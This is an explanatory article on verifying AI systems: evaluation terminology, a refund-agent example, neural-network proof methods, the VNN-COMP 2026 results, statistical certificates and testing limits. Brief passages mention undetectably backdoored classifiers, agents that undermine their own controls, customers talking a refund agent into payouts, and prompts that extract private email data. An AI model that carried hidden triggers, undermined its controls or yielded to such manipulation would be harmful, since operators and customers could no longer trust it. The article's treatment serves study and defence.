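# Verifying AI systems, and what it means for finding and understanding their failures

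## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means checking a stated claim about it against evidence that someone else could examine. The claim can be broad ("this program never pays out more than €200") or narrow ("this one answer is right"). The practice is much older than AI. Most of its vocabulary comes from engineers who build computing systems for aircraft or power plants and have long had to justify others' trust in their work. When a system learns its behaviour from data, claims about it are harder to check and its failures are harder to trace.

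Most current AI systems have at their core a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers a₁ to aₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight w, adds them up together with a constant b, and applies a simple function to the total. With one common function, which turns negative totals into zero, the unit's output is

max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b).

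During training, a program rather than a person sets the network's weights. It runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A language model is a very large network trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and running it repeatedly produces whole answers. The software usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. An agent is a language model with tools attached. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), such agents retrieve information, call other software, keep state from step to step, plan sequences of actions and change things in the digital or physical world.

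Suppose an online shop uses an agent to approve refunds. Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery. The agent may pay up to €200 on its own and must pass anything larger to an employee. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either calls the payment tool or sends a refusal. A vendor built it for the shop on top of another company's language model. The example is invented but plausible. Pan and colleagues' list of recent failures includes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

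### Verification and its neighbours

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes how evaluation, verification, validation and testing relate in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard. Evaluation is the broadest term, and means using a documented method to determine how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods and can serve either goal.

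NIST uses the definition of verification from ISO 9000, a general standard on quality management. Verification ensures that what the developers produced meets the requirements they received. The vendor of the refund assistant compares it with the shop's list of requirements, which includes the 30-day limit and the €200 limit. Validation checks whether the list was the right one. For example, the assistant may obey the 30-day rule perfectly and therefore turn away a customer whose new coat came apart on day 31, even though the shop would have liked to keep that customer. NIST notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting.

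In NIST's strict sense, testing is a repeatable procedure that measures something specified in advance. For example, the vendor might run the assistant on 1,000 old refund requests and count how often its decision matches the one an experienced clerk made. Engineers call the source of the right answers the oracle. Here the oracle is the clerk, but it can also be a proof checker, a test suite or a later outcome.

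Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation. For the shop, this could be a weekly count of refunds, complaints and reversed payments. Rao and colleagues consider monitoring a necessary complement to tests before release, because controlled tests miss much of what happens in real use and the same input can lead to different behaviour.

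*Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an audit as an internal or external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law, a standard or a code of conduct. An auditor might compare the shop's refund decisions with a consumer-protection code, and would work largely from records. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* is meant, among other things, to give auditors standardised test records.

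The definitions remain open. NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August 2026, and it first asked for comment on the meaning of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. ISO and IEC have not settled the definitions either. Their *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) begins with the guarded statement that "some" AI systems can be verified against specifications. That draft went back to its committee in October 2025, and its successor, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), was also a draft.

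### What a check depends on

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and a property is one checkable claim drawn from it. "Never pays more than €200 without an employee's approval" is a property, but "treats customers fairly" becomes one only when someone spells out which decisions would be unfair. NIST acknowledges that some requirements can't be made precise enough to verify. A shop can still interview customers about fairness, but NIST warns that such methods can introduce more subjectivity.

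A checker who cannot see the evidence cannot verify even a precise claim. The refund customer sees a message approving or refusing the refund. The shop sees the order, the delivery date and the payment. The vendor may be the only one who sees the assistant's full instructions, and only the model's developer has the weights and the training data. So the shop can check whether a refusal followed the 30-day rule, but the customer may not know which delivery date the shop has on file and has to take the shop's word. NIST describes the same split along the supply chain. The developer understands the model but rarely learns how others use it, while the end user knows how it is used but lacks the technical insight.

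The choice of how to verify a system also depends on the time and expertise required. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a refund and the assistant decides 10,000 requests a day, checking all of them takes more than 330 hours of work every day, so the shop may save little or no labor by using the assistant. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft sets out a spectrum on which stronger assurance generally requires more expertise. Outside verifiers must also often go through large amounts of data, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for validation and verification programmes*, including information on how the people behind a claim defined, collected and recorded their figures.

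### Five kinds of claim

People make at least five different kinds of claim about a system like the refund assistant, and each calls for its own evidence.

| What the claim concerns | An instance | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | No message whatever makes the assistant pay more than €200 on its own | A proof, or one message that does |
| A failure rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its decisions break the 30-day rule | A large enough sample of realistic requests, with the right decision for each |
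| One output | The approval of €84 for a pair of boots was correct | The policy, the order record, and an oracle that can apply one to the other |
| One occasion | On 3 March the assistant looked up the delivery date before it paid | A trustworthy record from that day |
| A cause | It paid because the customer wrote that a manager had already agreed | Evidence that, with all else equal, it refuses when the message lacks that sentence |

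A message that gets the assistant to pay out €250 is a counterexample, an input on which the system violates a property. It disproves the claim about all messages, but the claim about 1 decision in 1,000 may well still be true. A low failure rate, in turn, does not establish that the boots qualified for a refund. Claims about all inputs are the hardest to support because nobody can try every possible message, and NIST considers the alternative, mathematical proof, not generally achievable for large models.

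A good record can show what the assistant did on 3 March, but it can't fully show why. A claim about why also concerns what the assistant would have done if the message had been different, which no record of that day contains.

A bad process can also produce a correct output. Suppose the assistant approves a refund that the policy allows, but does so because the customer claimed to be the owner's cousin. Pan and colleagues would count this as a failure, since they define reliable reasoning as having sound steps as well as a sound conclusion. They count it as a success when a system detects that its information is incomplete and hands the case to a person. A shop that scores only final decisions would get both cases wrong, counting the refund as a success and the handover as a failure. The claim the shop chooses to verify therefore determines which events it will treat as failures.

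### From fault to failure

Engineers had a scheme for describing failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a version that grew from a joint committee founded in 1980. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

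Suppose the shop has cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, but somebody forgot to delete the old policy page from the folder the assistant searches. The old page is a fault, which stays dormant as long as every search returns the new page. When a customer's wording brings up the old page, the fault becomes active and the model works from text containing the wrong limit, which is an error. If the customer is asking on day 12, the error has no effect outside the system, because both limits allow the refund. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside. But if the customer is asking on day 47, the assistant pays a refund that the new policy doesn't allow, and the error has led to a failure. That failure can then act as a fault in the next system, as when the shop's accounting software records the payment as a legitimate refund and includes it in the next forecast.

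The word "adjudged" matters in practice because investigators may judge the cause of the same failure differently. One may blame the forgotten page, and another the lack of any check on payments after day 30. Both may be right, since Avižienis and colleagues observe that failures often have several coexisting faults behind them.

Their definition also judges failure by what the system is for, rather than by its specification. An assistant can follow a badly written specification exactly and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only by its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

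### Noticing, reconstructing, explaining

After the wrong refund on day 47, somebody first has to notice it. The customer has no reason to complain, and the approval looks like every other approval. This is a silent failure, one that produces no error message and looks like normal output. (Avižienis and colleagues call it "unsignaled"; in their vocabulary a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all.)

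Reconstructing the failure is a separate job. The shop has to establish which message came in, which policy page the search returned, what the assistant did and in what order, and which version of it was running. This requires logs, which are the surrounding software's records of inputs, outputs, versions and events. Explaining the failure means finding out why the events happened as they did and which change would have prevented them.

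Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the others. Noticing a failure requires checking an output or a rate, reconstructing it requires a claim about one occasion, and explaining it requires a claim about its cause. The shop's accountant may notice that refunds rose by a tenth in May and never identify a single wrong one. A complete log may sit on a disk for a year without anyone suspecting that it documents a failure. An investigator can know every step of the refund on day 47 without knowing whether the old page, the customer's pleading or chance led to the decision.

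In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, lists the phases as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The list has a phase for detection but no separate phase for finding the cause.

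### Why learned systems strain the scheme

In a conventional refund program, a programmer writes the intended behaviour as a line of code that refuses payment more than 30 days after delivery. If somebody typed 300 instead of 30, an engineer can identify the fault, and the procedure that Avižienis and colleagues describe works: verify, diagnose the fault, correct it, then verify again in case the correction broke something else.

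The assistant contains no such line. Its instructions may include a sentence about 30 days, but what the network does with that sentence depends on weights that were set by training on quite different texts. No single weight represents the limit. An engineer who finds a wrong refund cannot look up what the network should have computed at that point, and rewording the instruction may change decisions that have nothing to do with dates. The training data are not much help either, because, as NIST notes, they may be unavailable or too extensive to review.

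Often there is no written requirement for the output either. The shop wrote down two limits, but its customers write about broken zips, dead relatives and parcels damaged by a neighbour's dog. The policy doesn't cover most of these cases, so two sensible clerks could disagree about whether a given decision was a failure. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as the first of their challenges. The Air Canada case was easier, since the chatbot's information could be called inaccurate only if there was a fare rule to compare it with.

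Moving from verifying components to verifying a whole system is also difficult. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong, yet no component appears to have failed when examined alone. Whether the search tool failed by returning an old document depends on whether anybody had required it to return only current ones, which is again the problem of the missing specification.

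Evidence about learned systems also goes out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, because results from the earlier configuration may no longer hold. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft adds that it can be hard to know a test's expected result beforehand in a changing environment, and that consistent behaviour is not always desirable.

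Still, the contrast with conventional software is easy to exaggerate. Avižienis and colleagues warned that specifications are likely to contain faults, and that most of the faults left in large software are hard to reproduce. Much of any AI system is also ordinary code. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers restrict an agent as if it were an untrusted account, and translate its operating rules into permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot override. For the refund assistant, this could be a few lines of code in front of the payment system that reject any refund above €200 or after day 30 unless an employee has approved it. Whether these limits hold for all inputs then depends on those lines and the delivery dates in the database, whatever the network does, and a programmer can check the lines in an afternoon. The gate does not help decide whether the customer with the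 coat should have had an exception on day 31.

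## What can be proved about a neural network?

A reader can learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights, unlike from the few lines of the payment gate. But the network is still a fixed calculation, and a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that it satisfies a property for every input in some region. Tests can't prove this because the region usually contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

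### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each have any value from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Engineers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 3.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can have. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. A bound of 4 neither proves the property nor supplies an input that violates it. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x₂. The two units can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.

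A more careful method splits the problem into cases. Each unit is either active, passing its total on unchanged, or inactive, passing on zero. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear formula.

| Case | Formula for y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both units active | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ active | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 |

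Every input falls under one of the four cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. Anyone who has the weights can check this argument. If the property had been that y never exceeds 1.5, the same case analysis would have produced a counterexample, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.

### Fewer cases

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases. A tiny network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers therefore delay splitting into cases for as long as possible.

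Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If a unit's total z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the bent graph. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. This gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding the two cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The linear bounds prove the property without splitting because they bound each unit in terms of the inputs.

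They only just manage it, and they could not prove that y never exceeds 2.5. For that a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits on one unit at a time and recomputes the bounds in each branch:

- If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2. This branch is finished.
- If h₁ is active, the bound becomes y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits again, on h₂.
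- With both units active y is 2x₁, and with only h₁ active it is x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so both branches are finished.

Three branches are enough here, and the saving can be enormous in a large network. A verifier can also split the input region instead of the units. If we treat positive and negative x₂ separately, plain intervals give y ≤ 3 in each half. Splitting the input region works well with five inputs but badly with an image of 3,072 numbers.

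The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds, uses each branch's constraints to compute the next round of bounds, and runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

An exact verifier must decide whether any input makes a network violate a given property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) first proved, in *Reluplex*, that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem in NP, a large class that includes finding values that make a logical formula true. To see the connection to logic, let a, b and c be inputs that are 0 for false and 1 for true. The unit max(0, 1 − a − b −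 c) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so it computes whether the clause "a or b or c" fails. A network with one such unit per clause can represent a whole formula, and an input that makes every unit output 0 is a solution to the formula. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, every exact verifier will take impractically long on some networks, however well it is engineered.

A worst-case result doesn't establish how hard a particular network is to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode logical formulas in roughly this way, each with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all of them.

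### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and none if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it would be right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

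Thirteen tools took part in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main track of 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it received no penalties for wrong answers.

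The overall share conceals large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
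| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| ViT | Image classification with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The parameters are the weights and constants learned in training. As the last two rows show, their number is a poor guide to how difficult verification is. The difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while the cersyve benchmark requires a proof over the entire range of states of a controlled machine. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve instances, but those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and between two and six inputs.

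The 93.8% also applies to a collection that verification researchers assembled and voted on. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP. The researchers who proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets removed images that a basic method could already verify, which lowers the figure. Most of the image properties are modest, covering one picture and all the pictures that differ from it by a slight change in each pixel. Proving such a property guarantees that the label stays the same across those pictures, but not that it is right.

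Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate got 85.4% of ordinary test images right, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify a correct and stable answer for only 60.3%. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, leaving it unknown whether the network is safe at those points.

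### Who checks the verifier?

When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on that input, but rounding can make the result unclear. A specification describes exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds after each operation, and the rounding depends on the software and the order of the additions. Suppose the property is that an output never exceeds 3, and the true maximum is exactly 3. For the input that produces this maximum, one program may compute 3.00001 and another 2.99999, so they would disagree about whether the property holds.

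Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and refutes any tool that claimed a proof. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers call this a compromise because their reference calculation also involves rounding.

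Tools normally report that a property holds without providing a proof that an outsider could check. The competition's organisers penalise a false claim only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a faulty tool that answered "holds" for every instance would also have scored 200. The proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose such faults. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 ViT proofs may all be sound, but the competition provides only weak evidence that they are.

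Some benchmarks are designed to catch faulty verifiers. SoundnessBench, for example, includes deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual attacks. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, received eight. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring tools to support any claim that a property holds with a proof that a separate program can check.

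### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. At each position in a text, attention computes a score for every other position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information there. With K positions and scores s₁ to s_K, the weight of position j is

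aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

This function, the softmax, makes each position's weight depend on every position's score, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. It is curved throughout, unlike a ReLU, which has two straight pieces, so a verifier has to enclose it in looser bounds.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows only that each score lies in some interval, and wants the smallest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K for given numbers c₁ to c_K. If all scores but one stay fixed, the expression moves in a single direction as that score rises, so the minimum can always be reached with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2^K combinations. The paper then sorts the positions by increasing c and shows that the best combination gives high scores to the first few positions and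 low scores to the rest. This leaves only K + 1 candidates, so with 16 positions the verifier checks 17 combinations instead of 65,536.

They tested the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using only images the networks already classified correctly. When the task was to tell 0 from 1 and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a change of up to 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. Most images in the ten-digit task therefore still had no proof, even though researchers regard the task as easy.

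*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty to the attention score, which is the product of a query from the current position and a key from another. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently despite the softmax. If both can vary, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two positions. Ataei's method computes an approximate bound and limits how far it can be from the true worst case. On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from standard linear bound propagation. Each bound covers one head under small numerical changes to its input, and doesn't cover the word that the whole model produces.

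Ataei also points out that existing attention verifiers come with no guarantee of how loose their bounds are, so when a proof fails, the model may be fragile or the verifier may just be too crude.

The two ViT networks in the competition are far smaller than deployed systems. The larger one has 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and an accuracy of about 60% on its images. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, has more than 50,000 times as many.

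Treating a model as a black box doesn't help prove a claim about all inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sound black-box verifier may, in the worst case, need roughly as many queries as there are possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten fragments. The paper instead translates a transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that computer scientists know how to analyse. So far the method covers only a transformer with one layer, and the automaton only approximates it. The method also needs the model's output on every text up to a chosen length, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with that length.

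A more practical approach is to verify a small network that takes the large one's output. The safeNLP benchmark does this for questions such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The proposers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their points, and the verifier had to show that the whole box gets the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover neither rephrasings that fall outside the box nor the language model that produced the numbers.

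### Statistical certificates

Some researchers use the word "certificate" for a different kind of result. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that the methods described so far are incompatible with modern language models because they scale badly, lose precision and need the weights, which companies often keep secret. Language models also have so many possible inputs that some will cause failures, as attacks regularly confirm. No verifier, however powerful, could prove that no input leads to a bad answer, because that claim is false.

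Chaudhary and colleagues therefore certify the probability that a model answers acceptably. Users of their programming language, Lumos, describe a distribution of prompts, for example by listing related questions and the ways a conversation can move from one to the next. The software draws independent prompts from this distribution, runs the model on them, and counts the acceptable answers. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts the count into a range for the true probability, at a stated confidence level. In one test, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

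For the refund assistant, a statistical certificate might establish, with 95% confidence, that at least 98% of messages from a given distribution get a decision that follows the policy. The certificate depends on an oracle that can tell good answers from bad, and on the choice of distribution, since customers may write in ways that the person who chose it never thought of. Although the mathematics behind the interval is exact, the certificate is the same kind of evidence as the failure rates that testers estimate.

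The two approaches can also work together. Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts, then used a deterministic verifier to bound how likely the model was to reveal the email information in response to each one, considering all the answers it could give. The result is still a statistical claim because the prompts were sampled, but it has no uncertainty from sampling the answers.

### What theory rules out

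People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as proof that nobody can verify AI. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

An example shows why. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever pays out more than €200. For any program P that makes no payments itself, we can write a new program that runs P and then pays €250. The new program pays out more than €200 if and only if P eventually stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

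None of this applies to the question of whether a fixed network satisfies a property on a bounded region. The network performs the same finite calculation for every input, so it always stops. On a computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a machine could try them all. The two-input example, with 32 bits for each input, has at most 2⁶⁴ pairs. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, which is the subject of the NP-completeness result and varies from network to network.

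The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can also write a particular program and its proof together, discarding any version whose proof fails. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, published a machine-checked proof of this kind in 2009. An agent that can write and run its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, comes closer to the conditions of the theorem. Even then, a shop using such an agent can limit the payments it may make and prove that the limit works.

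Someone may also create the difficulty on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a hidden trigger that no efficient test of its outputs can detect and that, for some training methods, no efficient inspection of its weights can detect either.

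### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proofs about AI starts from a system's effects on the world, not just its network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability, for example that the chance of a harmful outcome is below one in a million.

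Under the proposal, an AI system could, for instance, put forward a plan or a simpler controller, and the verifier would check it before anyone used it. Nobody would have to prove things about every weight of a giant model. The refund gate works the same way on a much smaller scale, with two limits in place of a model of the world.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. The threats that people worry about most involve biology, human behaviour and large technical systems, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions precisely and keep inspecting the machines, since a proof about a device is of little use once the device has worn out or been tampered with. Dickson also doubts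 that advanced AI will solve these problems before it becomes dangerous itself.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and helps maintain the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, made a related argument in a 2024 talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a proof is only as good as the model and assumptions it rests on, and that important failures often come from what the model left out. On this view, working on proofs can take attention away from less elegant measures that work on real systems.

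Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that every guarantee is relative to a model, but denies that the proposal promised certainty about the world. She argues that a model can be conservative, can include its own uncertainty, and needs only enough detail for its purpose. David Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), takes driving as an example and argues that useful proofs about it are possible as long as people state their assumptions openly.

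A rule for following another car shows what such a proof involves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published it in 2017 as part of a formal model of safe driving. Let v be the speed of the car behind, w the speed of the car in front, t the reaction time, a the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time, b the braking it can be sure of afterwards, and B the hardest braking of the front car. The rear car avoids a collision if it keeps a distance of at least

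vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The first terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels. If both drive at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. On an icy road b may fall to 2, and the safe distance rises to about 95 metres. A car that keeps 40 metres can then crash even though the proof contains no mistake.

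Both sides could accept this example. They agree that the guarantee holds within the model but disagree about how often real harm comes from outside it and how much work a good enough model would take. Those are empirical questions, and the answers probably differ between a car on a motorway and an agent that talks to millions of people. For general-purpose systems, the critics currently have the stronger argument, because none of these publications contains a worked guarantee for one. For narrow tasks with known physics, or for software with few permissions, Manheim's position seems right.

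### What a proof is worth after a failure

Suppose somebody has proved that the small network from the start of this section never outputs more than 3 when its inputs are between −1 and 1, and one day it outputs 3.4. The investigator doesn't need to look for strange behaviour within that range, since the proof excludes it. An input may have been outside the range. For example, x₁ = 1.7 and x₂ = 0 give exactly 3.4. If the recorded inputs were within the range, the investigator can check whether the weights in use match those in the proof, and then look for a fault in the software that ran the network or in the verifier.

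The payment gate is a more typical case. Its programmer has proved that it never allows a refund of more than €200 without an employee's approval, but the shop discovers that a customer received €250. The assistant may have made two payments of €125, each within the limit. In that case the gate worked as specified, but the specification should have limited the total for each order. Or the assistant may have reached the payment system by a route that bypassed the gate, in which case the proof rested on a false assumption. Or somebody may have changed the gate after the proof, which then didn't cover the version the shop was running.

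The proof rules out the possibility that the gate, as proved, let through a single refund above the limit, whatever persuaded the assistant to attempt the payment. The investigator can therefore focus on the specification, the assumptions and the code that was actually running.

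## How much can testing show?

Nobody has a proof for most claims about language models, so the evidence has to come from running the system and counting its failures. Suppose the refund assistant's vendor claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its decisions break the 30-day rule. The vendor tests the assistant on 3,000 old requests and finds no errors. This is just enough to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, provided the tests meet several conditions.

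### What a clean run rules out

Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them in a row come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

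p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is about 3/n. For the vendor's 3,000 tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A service with that failure rate and a million uses a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures. At two minutes of a clerk's time per test, 3,000 tests take 100 hours and 3 million take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

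A single failure weakens the result considerably. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so with one wrong decision in 3,000 the vendor can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. If the vendor corrects the fault, it can't count the other 2,999 results as a clean run, because they came from the assistant as it was before the correction.

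Estimating a low failure rate takes even more tests than putting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million random tests to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. A run of 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough to put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate.

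### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

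Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could find and remove bugs until the software was good enough, and predict its reliability from the rate of improvement. They used data from an experiment in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.08%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

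Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second per test requires only 16 days of testing. Language models have a similar advantage, since their developers can run thousands of copies at once. But testers must also determine whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

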